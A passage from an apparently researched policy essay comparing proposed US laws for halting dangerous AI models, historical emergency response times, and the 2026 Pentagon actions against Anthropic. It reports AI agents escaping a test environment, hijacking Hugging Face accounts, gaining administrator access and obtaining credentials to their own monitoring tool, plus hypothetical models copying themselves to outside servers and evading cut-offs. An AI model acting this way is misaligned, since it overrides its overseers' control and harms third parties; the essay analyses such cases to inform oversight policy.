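The Kill Switch Act also requires officials to verify that a company has obeyed, which section 8 does not. The FRONTIER Act adds criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, and these may matter more than the fines. Forty-five days of fines at $10 million a day comes to $450 million. A leading lab might be willing to pay that to keep its main product running, but its executives would be less willing to go to prison for it.

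Congress could pass both bills, but only with an amendment. As the bills stand, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block a Kill Switch order whenever officials based it on an imminent catastrophic risk. A reference to section 8 in the Kill Switch Act would solve this.

### Approval before release

Other proposals would let the government intervene earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Transformer's December comparison covers three later proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator inside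 the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a halt order, the model keeps running until officials act, whereas under a licensing rule, the company waits until they do. Licensing therefore protects well against a missed emergency, provided that the danger begins with the release, but it protects poorly against an official with a grudge, who can hurt a company by delaying a decision on its application. A deadline for decisions and a right to go to court would help, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment would probably require both if courts treat approval as a permit for speech.

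In the Friday case, approval before release would come too late, because the lab is already using the model internally. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also calls independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and says the law should require them at every company.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. On a Friday night, an evaluator already in the building could read the logs and tell the Secretary whether the report was plausible, which would speed up a justified order and might expose a mistaken one. But if the evaluators answer to an administration with a grudge against the company, they could also look for a reason to use the power. Much would depend on who appoints them and whether the company can see what they report.

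The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could make emergencies rarer, because officials would decide in advance and with less hurry. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

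Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and a release carried by Targeted News Service said that the full text would follow. The revision keeps a power to block dangerous models and, unlike the July bill, leaves stronger state laws in place. Transformer notes that it sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not give the groups behind the September letter what they asked for. A lab's rights would depend on the statutory wording, especially on when a court may hear its case, so the summary is not a substitute for the full text.

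### The Friday evening as a real emergency

Suppose the evaluator is the lab's licensed verifier and is right that the model has been copying itself to outside servers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce consults the Under Secretary by telephone and signs a preliminary determination that a model evading its developer's control could do more than $1 billion of damage. The Secretary adds a paragraph on why there is no time to give notice, and officials serve the order before midnight. The bill allows this speed but does not guarantee it, since a more cautious verifier could have taken until Monday evening to make the referral.

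By Monday the congressional committees have a copy. The lab asks for a hearing that day, so the Secretary has until day 33 to decide. In this version, the verifier's records confirm the report within two weeks. On day 14 the Secretary rules against the lab and issues a final order, which keeps the model off until day 104 without a renewal. The lab can now sue, but a judge is unlikely to call the order arbitrary.

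The order is weakest against copies of the model on other people's servers. It binds the lab, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. That would cover a cloud company that knowingly helps the lab keep the model running, but not a stranger whose computer the model has broken into.

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials have to show on Friday that people have lost control of the model, which the lab denies. They also have to argue that the bill lets them restrict a model the lab has never released. If they succeed on both points, the shutdown could be quicker than under the FRONTIER Act, because the lab already has working controls. Officials can then verify that the model is off. The lab has until Sunday night to appeal, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has to answer by the following Friday. The order stays in force throughout. But officials could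 not stop the lab from training a successor with the same fault.

### The same evening as a pretext

Now suppose the lab has criticized the president, whose officials would welcome a reason to act against it. An engineer sets a permission incorrectly, and the model writes some files to the wrong server. The Secretary of Commerce can sign the same determination. The lab asks for a hearing on Saturday morning, and the Secretary waits until day 31 to hold it and rule. By then the lab has seen the evidence and explained the error, but the Secretary upholds the order anyway. The order lapses on day 38. There is no final order, so no court has jurisdiction over an ordinary challenge, and the Secretary has not had to publish anything. Members of Congress have known since the first Monday and may have protested. The lab has still lost more than five weeks, and every other lab has seen the government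 punish a critic of the president.

Under the July text, the Secretary could go on to issue a final order, but that would let the lab go to court. A Secretary acting in bad faith would therefore be safer using a pretext only briefly and stopping before a final order.

The Kill Switch Act would make the pretext harder to use, because officials would have to describe a misplaced file as a loss of control. The lab would also get a decision on its appeal within a week. It could then probably sue under the general law on agency decisions, about a month before it could expect a hearing decision under the FRONTIER Act. But if the judge deferred to officials, the lab would be worse off under the Kill Switch Act, because the order would have no end date.

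Adding aviation's separate ruling on urgency to the FRONTIER Act would change the outcome when the emergency is a pretext, without delaying action in a real one. A judge would have to decide by the second Friday whether the model still needed to be off, and could compare the Secretary's order with the verifier's records and the lab's explanation of the file permission. The Secretary could still switch the model off on the first night, but an unsupported halt might last seven days instead of 38.

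## How long safeguards take and how long an AI emergency allows

A rule that a judge must decide within a week is useful only if courts can work that fast and a week is soon enough to deal with the danger. Past emergencies show how quickly courts, legislatures and regulators can act. The evidence on how much time an AI emergency allows comes from one well-documented emergency, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, and many lesser incidents.

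### Courts in a hurry

The Pentagon Papers case was one of the fastest fully argued cases in American history. The New York Times began printing the secret study on Sunday 13 June 1971. The Nixon administration asked it to stop on Monday and sued on Tuesday. A district judge banned further publication that day, before deciding who was right. On Saturday he ruled against the government, but appeal judges kept the ban in place. The Supreme Court took the case on 25 June, heard it the next day and ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, 15 days after the first suit, compared with about eight weeks for the earlier steel seizure case.

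The need for a court's permission delayed the government by only hours. The other 15 days of delay fell on the newspaper. A prior check can therefore be quick if the judge decides only whether to keep things as they are while both sides prepare. This is close to a provisional order, except that a judge signs it first.

Two justices who sided with the government in the Pentagon Papers case said that speed made the later rulings worse. Justice Harlan called the Court "almost irresponsibly feverish", and Chief Justice Burger wrote that "no member of this Court knows all the facts." The study ran to about 7,000 pages, and an AI lab's logs could be far longer. The ban on the New York Times also failed to keep the study secret, because the Washington Post started printing it on 18 June and more newspapers followed.

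Judges can be faster still when the question is simple. In a 2013 case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges in Utah had issued electronic warrants in as little as five minutes. But those judges see the same kind of request every week, and no judge is that familiar with reports about frontier models.

### Legislatures in a hurry

Franklin Roosevelt took office on Saturday 4 March 1933, in the middle of a run on the banks. Early on Monday he closed every bank in the country under a First World War statute on trading with the enemy, a doubtful legal basis. Congress met on Thursday and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. The House debated it for about forty minutes, and most members had no copy to read. The act also approved the bank closure, which Roosevelt had ordered three days earlier without waiting for a vote.

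After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took three days to authorise military force, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. President Bush signed the authorisation four days later. Later presidents relied on it to fight groups that had played no part in the attacks.

The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill, more than 300 pages long, on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it in a single day without a formal vote, and it became law on 25 March. Ministers imposed the lockdown through regulations under a different law, a public health act from 1984, and the Commons did not approve the regulations until 4 May. Even though ministers already had this power, they took three days to make the regulations after the prime minister announced the lockdown.

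In all three cases, the rule that only a legislature can make law caused only a short delay, and where days mattered the executive could use another power. British ministers lost more time deciding what to do than they lost to this rule. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave by about 23,000.

A legislature can evidently act within a week when everyone can see the crisis and the parties agree that it is real. But in the Friday case, the evaluator's report is confidential and the lab disputes it. A vote as quick as the one in 1933 would also protect poorly against a pretext, since members who have not read the bill are unlikely to notice if the president's evidence is weak. Legislatures are more useful for deciding in advance who may halt a model and on what grounds.

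### When officials wait for more evidence

On 15 August 2001 a flight school in Minnesota told the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little flying experience who was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted time in the country. They suspected he meant to hijack a plane, and they wanted to search his laptop.

They could seek two kinds of warrant. An ordinary warrant required probable cause to believe that the search would find evidence of a crime, and FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak. A foreign intelligence warrant required probable cause that he was acting for a foreign power, which the statute defines to include terrorist groups. French intelligence had linked him to rebels in Chechnya, but officials at headquarters wrongly believed that the group had to be a "recognised" foreign power. The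 FBI did not apply to a court for either warrant until 11 September, 26 days after the arrest, when it obtained an ordinary one within hours of the attacks.

Most of this delay came from how officials read the rule, since no judge ever saw a request, but the rule itself also played a part. In 2004 Congress extended it to foreign terrorism suspects with no known group behind them. That year, 9/11 Commission staff reported that agents still found the application process long and slow. It is uncertain whether a search would have prevented the attacks. The laptop held little about the plot, although Moussaoui's notebook could have led investigators to a plotter in Germany.

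The time judges take to rule is an incomplete measure of the delay a prior check causes, because officials who expect a refusal may spend weeks improving an application or may not apply at all. In this case, an emergency power to search first would not have helped, because it required the same evidence that headquarters thought was missing. A lower standard for a first, temporary step might have helped, or a way for the agents in Minnesota to reach a judge without headquarters' approval.

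When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could by statute ground the aircraft without a court's approval, as soon as its head believed that an emergency required immediate action. Perez records that China grounded the model on 11 March and the European regulator did so on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March, the last of the main aviation regulators to act. On 12 March the FAA's acting head had said that there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He reversed his position the next day, citing new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data.

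Officials chose to wait three days for evidence linking the two crashes, though no rule required it. Nobody died because of that delay, but an earlier one was much worse. After the first MAX crashed in October 2018, an FAA analysis that December estimated that the design flaw, if not fixed, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and 157 people died in the second crash.

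Regulators can be slower to act when the company holds the evidence, as one case involving AI shows. On 2 October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permits immediately, without going to court, but did not do so until 24 October. The department says Cruise first showed it video that ended before the dragging, and that it did not receive the full footage until 13 October, 11 days after the crash. It then took another 11 days to suspend the permits.

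### The Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own test, OpenAI could have ended the test at any time without approval from a regulator, judge or legislature.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents hijack Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site for weaknesses |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
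| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its servers, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its public statement. OpenAI said its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face could defend its machines without knowing who was attacking, but it had no control over the agents. OpenAI did, but was slow to realise that they were responsible. According to Perez, it realised this four days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) gives a longer delay, and *How did OpenAI miss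 its own agent going rogue?* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, says more than a week. The figures may differ because they are measured from different events.

Later reports also put the start of the trouble earlier. In late July, The News International dated the first escape attempts to about 9 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, then reported from OpenAI's technical review that the company had seen warning signs in late May and on 27 June. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) traced hostile activity against Hugging Face back to May. The emergency had looked a few days long in July, but it had been developing for about two months.

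That leaves far more time for legal checks than the speed of the attack suggests. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the first reported access to Hugging Face's servers. If someone had gone to court on the day of the alert, a judge could have held a hearing on 30 June, 11 days before that access. Even a case that went all the way to the Supreme Court, if it moved as fast as the Pentagon Papers case, would have been decided on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion.

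The comparison is a little unfair, because the alert meant much less on 27 June than it does now. OpenAI's on-call staff understood the system better than any judge, had full authority to stop it, and thought they did not need to. A judge who heard their opinion would probably have agreed. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

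No government helped stop the agents. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about six weeks after the intrusion. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing. The Hugging Face case was therefore not a fluke, but it is still only one case. Its agents were trying to do well in a test of hacking skill, and a model trying to avoid detection might leave fewer signs.

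### What stopped harmful AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database covers many more cases, most of them much less serious. He used a copy from May 2026, so the study does not include the Hugging Face intrusion. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without access to each other's answers. They first coded whether AI was central to the harm, and Perez dropped 187 incidents where it was not. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether someone could have stopped it. Where their answers differed, Perez resolved the difference using rules he had set beforehand.

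The system was stopped in only 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. The company withdrew it in 76 of these, an agency or another part of the executive ordered a stop in 58, and a court did so in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut it off in 34, and an automatic cut-off inside the system stopped it in 32.

Perez then sorted the other 972 incidents by what had been missing:

- in 340, someone could have stopped the system with existing means and authority but did not;
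- in 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require their use;
- in 126, nobody had built the technical means.

The 506 incidents are cases where a legal power was missing, rather than cases where a court or legislature delayed someone who had one. They are a reason to create emergency powers, but they leave open whether those powers need a judge's approval. The 340 are closer to the OpenAI and FAA cases, in which people could have acted but did not.

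The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision and matter most here. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was the missing element in only 5 of the 35 involving agentic systems and 13 of the 64 involving physical harm. In the rest, the technical means were missing. However, most of the agentic systems that lacked technical means were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this is thin evidence about frontier models. Only two incidents in the whole collection involved a system that resisted being stopped, and one was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

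Perez acknowledges other limits to the study. The database contains only reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented harm without anyone noticing. The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60% of the time on whether someone could have stopped it. Perez re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five.

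The split between legal and technical gaps is the least secure result, and it has no agreement figure. It depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because victims lacked a remedy, even though no reliable technology can screen such content in advance. Classing those incidents as technical would make the legal share much smaller. A more basic problem for the question of delay is that the coding records whether a system stopped, not how many hours or days anyone spent getting permission.

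### Where the time goes

People who want the executive to act first often assume that courts and votes are what slow a government down. An order comes in time only if

*d* + *j* + *c* + *s* < *T*,

where *d* is the time it takes to notice a problem, *j* the time people take to decide that it is serious, *c* the time a legal check takes, *s* the time needed to carry out the stop, and *T* the time between the first sign and irreversible harm.

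In the Hugging Face case *c* was zero, and all the time went to noticing and deciding. It was also zero for the FAA, which spent its time on *j*, and for California's regulator, which lost the first 11 days because evidence was missing. Parliament took six days to pass the Coronavirus Act, less time than ministers spent deciding whether to lock down. Only the Moussaoui case gives the claim real support, and even there the delay came from officials who misread the law and never went to a judge.

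So legal checks were not the usual cause of delay in these cases, though the sample is small and somewhat biased. Regulators who deal with fast dangers can mostly act without a court, so courts had few chances to slow them down. The cases are therefore better evidence of how officials waste time when they already hold a power than of how much time they would lose if Congress made them get approval first.

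A legal check can also make an emergency order too late even when it causes only a small part of the delay. Suppose irreversible harm comes 30 days after the first sign, and people spend 29 of those days noticing the problem and deciding that it is serious. A three-day hearing takes only a tenth of the available time, but it would make the order two days late. Most of the delay comes from late detection, so better monitoring would leave more time for a hearing. That would help both people who fear a missed emergency and people who fear that emergency powers will be used on a pretext.

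Reporting deadlines also add to the time an emergency response takes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A judge on call could rule on a temporary order well within any of these periods. For a breach like the one at Hugging Face, cutting the reporting deadline from five days to one would save more time than removing the need for a judge's approval.

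Even a one-day deadline helps only once a company recognises that it has something to report, and OpenAI's staff did not recognise this on 27 June. A rule requiring certain alerts to go automatically to an outside evaluator, whatever the staff thought of them, would have been more likely to trigger the deadline.

### Minutes, days and months

Some failures are over before any official could hear of them. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent a large number of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It could switch the software off without anyone's permission, but its staff could not find the fault quickly enough. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning an error, and nobody had acted on them.

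A presidential emergency order, like a court hearing, would have been too slow to help Knight. At that speed, the stop has to be automatic. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices fell steeply within minutes, and a five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped halt the fall.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers of this kind for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. They are also hard to use as a pretext for abuse, like the automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants. They will sometimes trip for no good reason, so operators need to be able to reset them quickly.

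If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each with its own authorisation. Officials might start by isolating the system and watching it more closely, then shut down networks and computing centres, and as a last resort cut off electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The most severe steps need the most careful authorisation but may also be the most urgent, and he warns that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. Automatic cut-offs are also less dependable in this situation, because a system that can interfere with its monitor may be able to stop them from triggering. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool.

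Whether a stop should be automatic probably depends on how much damage it would do if it were a mistake. Disconnecting one model from the internet when it leaves its permitted environment is easy to reverse, so it can be automatic. Blacking out a region should not be automatic, but a legislature could decide beforehand who may give the order and who must agree, and those people could practise reaching one another at night.

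| Time before harm is hard to reverse | Example | Checks that fit before a stop | Checks that have to come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Automated systems failing faster than people can follow | Triggers that a legislature or regulator approved in advance | Everything else |
| Days | The Hugging Face intrusion after 9 July; the Friday case | A brief ruling from a judge on call, if one is available | Full hearing, legislative vote, rising burden of proof |
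| Months | Training a more capable model; steady improvement in algorithms | Full hearing, legislative vote, published evidence | Appeals and periodic renewal |

In an emergency that lasts days, supporters of prior checks and supporters of provisional orders disagree over a delay of only a few hours. A judge on call who has a security clearance and a technical adviser could approve a temporary halt on Friday night. Without such a judge, officials would have to halt the model themselves and go to court on Monday. The burden of setting up a rota of judges is small compared with the harm from an unjustified halt or a late one, but the Moussaoui case suggests that the rota would work only if the first ruling required only modest evidence and officials knew that.

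Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat, and points out that relaxing containment before the threat is removed brings back the original danger, because the system may have left dormant copies elsewhere. At the later hearing, a judge deciding whether to lift a halt therefore has to ask what investigators have done about possible copies, as well as whether the model is inactive now. Dealing with those copies can take longer than a 45-day order allows.

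When a government has months to act, urgency is a poor reason to skip a prior check. Developers plan large training runs long in advance, so a government that wants to forbid a lab's next one usually has time to publish its evidence and let the lab respond. If it waits until the run is nearly finished, much of the urgency is the result of its own delay.

Officials cannot always tell which kind of emergency they are in, and one kind can turn into another. In late May the trouble at OpenAI looked like a fault that engineers could correct over the summer, but by 11 July its agents were inside another company's servers. In the Friday case the model has already been outside its permitted environment for two days, so an honest official has good reason to think the next few hours matter. A dishonest official would call every case urgent, because officials face fewer checks when an emergency seems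 to be moving fast. A claim of urgency therefore needs its own evidence, such as signs that the model has been copying itself or reaching new machines.

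## Whether review stops pretextual use: two actions against Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk without first hearing from the company, claiming the matter was urgent. A federal judge in California found no urgency and thought the stated reasons were a pretext, but an appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. In June the government restricted two newer Anthropic models under export-control law, and access returned within three weeks.

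Although neither action used an AI emergency law, the two are the closest available test of whether later checks detect a pretext. In both cases, an administration that had quarrelled openly with Anthropic said it feared the company's models.

### How American courts identify pretext

American judges reviewing a federal agency's decision usually accept its stated reasons as the real ones. They look at the explanation the agency gave at the time and the documents behind it, not at what officials were privately thinking. A challenger who wants them to look further must make a strong showing of bad faith.

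The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the ruling on the census citizenship question. When Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced the question in March 2018, he said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But documents that the government had to hand over showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, long before the request. His staff had looked for another part of the government to request the data before the Justice Department agreed to do so. The department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

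The Supreme Court rejected Ross's explanation by five votes to four. It also held that a Secretary could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, so he lost only because his explanation was not genuine. He was free to try again with an honest explanation, but the forms had to go to the printer and the administration gave up within weeks.

This test suits AI emergencies in one respect. The justices said that a court may not reject a sound reason merely because the official also had an unstated one, so a court could still uphold an order against a dangerous model if the official also had a petty motive. But the case took 15 months. That delay did little harm because the question was not yet on any form, whereas a lab that officials had already halted could not wait that long.

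### A quarrel over terms of use

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

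In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides argued their case in the press.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat came close to a control order. It was also hard to reconcile with the first, since a supply-chain risk designation implies that Claude is too dangerous for military systems, while compelling its supply implies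 that it is too valuable to go without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to make the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

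Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the analysis in a four-page memo on 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Twenty-seven days before a court stepped in

Some agencies stopped using Claude within hours of the president's post. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about doing business with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

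Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, 27 days after the posts, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure until the court decides the case. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and called it "Orwellian" to think that officials could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with them. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay to suspend her ruling. According to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, by 8 April the government had removed the labels and allowed agencies and contractors to keep using Claude.

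Review therefore worked fairly well here, at least for the company. Anthropic estimated that a lasting ban would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government did not rebut that estimate. The company's losses before the injunction were clearly much smaller.

The effect on others is harder to undo. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about AI risks. Other companies were more likely to keep quiet than Anthropic, which could afford to sue the government ten days after the posts.

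### A second designation in a second court

Hegseth had used two statutes on 3 March, and Lin could rule on only one of them. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 11 March, Anthropic asked that court for a stay.

The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The three judges said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but compared the harm to each side instead of trying to answer them. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some losses it could never recover, but thought these were mainly financial, and noted that Amodei had said the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. Against these losses, they weighed the harm of "judicial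 management" of how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

The judges also thought Anthropic had not shown that the case had discouraged it from speaking, and Anthropic did keep criticising the government. But a judge who looks only at the company in court will miss executives at other companies who have decided to say nothing.

The court granted Anthropic a fast schedule. At the argument on 19 May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court ruled on 25 September, 170 days after granting the fast schedule. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from early March to remove Claude from its systems, so its deadline had passed about three weeks before the court decided whether the removal was legal.

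### Opposite rulings on the same motive

Lin gave her final ruling first, on 27 August, without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing and broken the statute. She also applied the census ruling and found signs of pretext.

One was timing. The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to prefer an outcome before his staff had studied it, and cited a case where the Supreme Court had allowed that. But the agency in that case spent six weeks on its review, while Michael wrote his memo in one business day.

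The government's reasons had also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic filed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A week later, Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, and by the summer the government was relying on the risk that Anthropic would poison a future version. Lin added that officials who truly feared sabotage would be unlikely to have kept negotiating a contract or discussing a new Anthropic model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

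A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority agreed Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the company was excluded because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

| | Designation under the narrower law | Designation under the 2018 law |
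|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked, 26 March | Stay refused, 8 April |
| Later ruling | Set aside, 27 August | Upheld, 25 September |
| Finding on motive | Retaliation for speech | Refusal of a contract term |
| Early December 2026 | Not in force | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Differences between the statutes explain much of this. The law Lin applied covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. The 2018 law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority read "manipulate" to include openly building in limits, whatever the motive, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

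On that reading, officials hardly need a pretext, because refusing the Pentagon's terms is itself a supply-chain risk. An official who wants to punish a company for refusing can say so and still win in court. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. When the conditions for using a power are too broad, review can fail to prevent abuse even if judges are independent and have the evidence. The same would apply to an AI statute that let officials halt any model they thought posed a material risk.

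The majority's treatment of the missing hearing matters just as much for provisional orders. The Pentagon had skipped advance notice, but it sent its materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The court held that these later steps made any error harmless. But Hegseth was reviewing an objection to his own decision, which he had called "final" in February. A hearing after the fact offers much less protection if the official who made the decision also conducts the hearing, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act.

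On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

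### Whether the Pentagon had something to fear

The best argument for the Pentagon is that, even if Anthropic is not malicious, the military would have to rely on new versions of Claude that it cannot fully check. Anthropic trains each version, and nobody can inspect a model's weights and rule out every hidden behaviour. Nor can the military keep an old version for ever and use AI "trapped in amber", in the majority's phrase. Officials could also point to an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working.

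Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a moderate version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

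That would be a good reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never contested, but it is a weaker reason to call the company a potential saboteur. A supplier planning to sabotage a model secretly would gain little by first announcing its objections. The Pentagon also tests each version before installing it, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic's staff supplied much of the technical evidence, but the government had months to contradict it and did not.

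Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commerce with Anthropic was the widest measure and is the clearest evidence of misuse. It would have done nothing to protect a weapons system from a faulty model, and the government admitted that no statute authorised it. The Pentagon probably had an honest reason to drop Claude, but it very probably went much further than that reason could justify. The D.C. Circuit's finding about the contract term explains why officials were angry at Anthropic, but not why they wanted to cut it off from companies that merely sold to the military.

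Several of the ruling's critics had backed Anthropic in court, so they are not neutral. One is CCIA, a technology trade association. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. The Cato Institute and Rozenshtein had also backed Anthropic, and both wrote about the June directive as well.

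### Measures that stay in force during review

How much harm later review prevents depends less on the final ruling than on whether the measure stays in force until then. One costly example is the emergency tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most national emergencies. The first took effect on 4 February 2025. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them. They had been in force for more than a year when the Supreme Court held on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise any tariffs.

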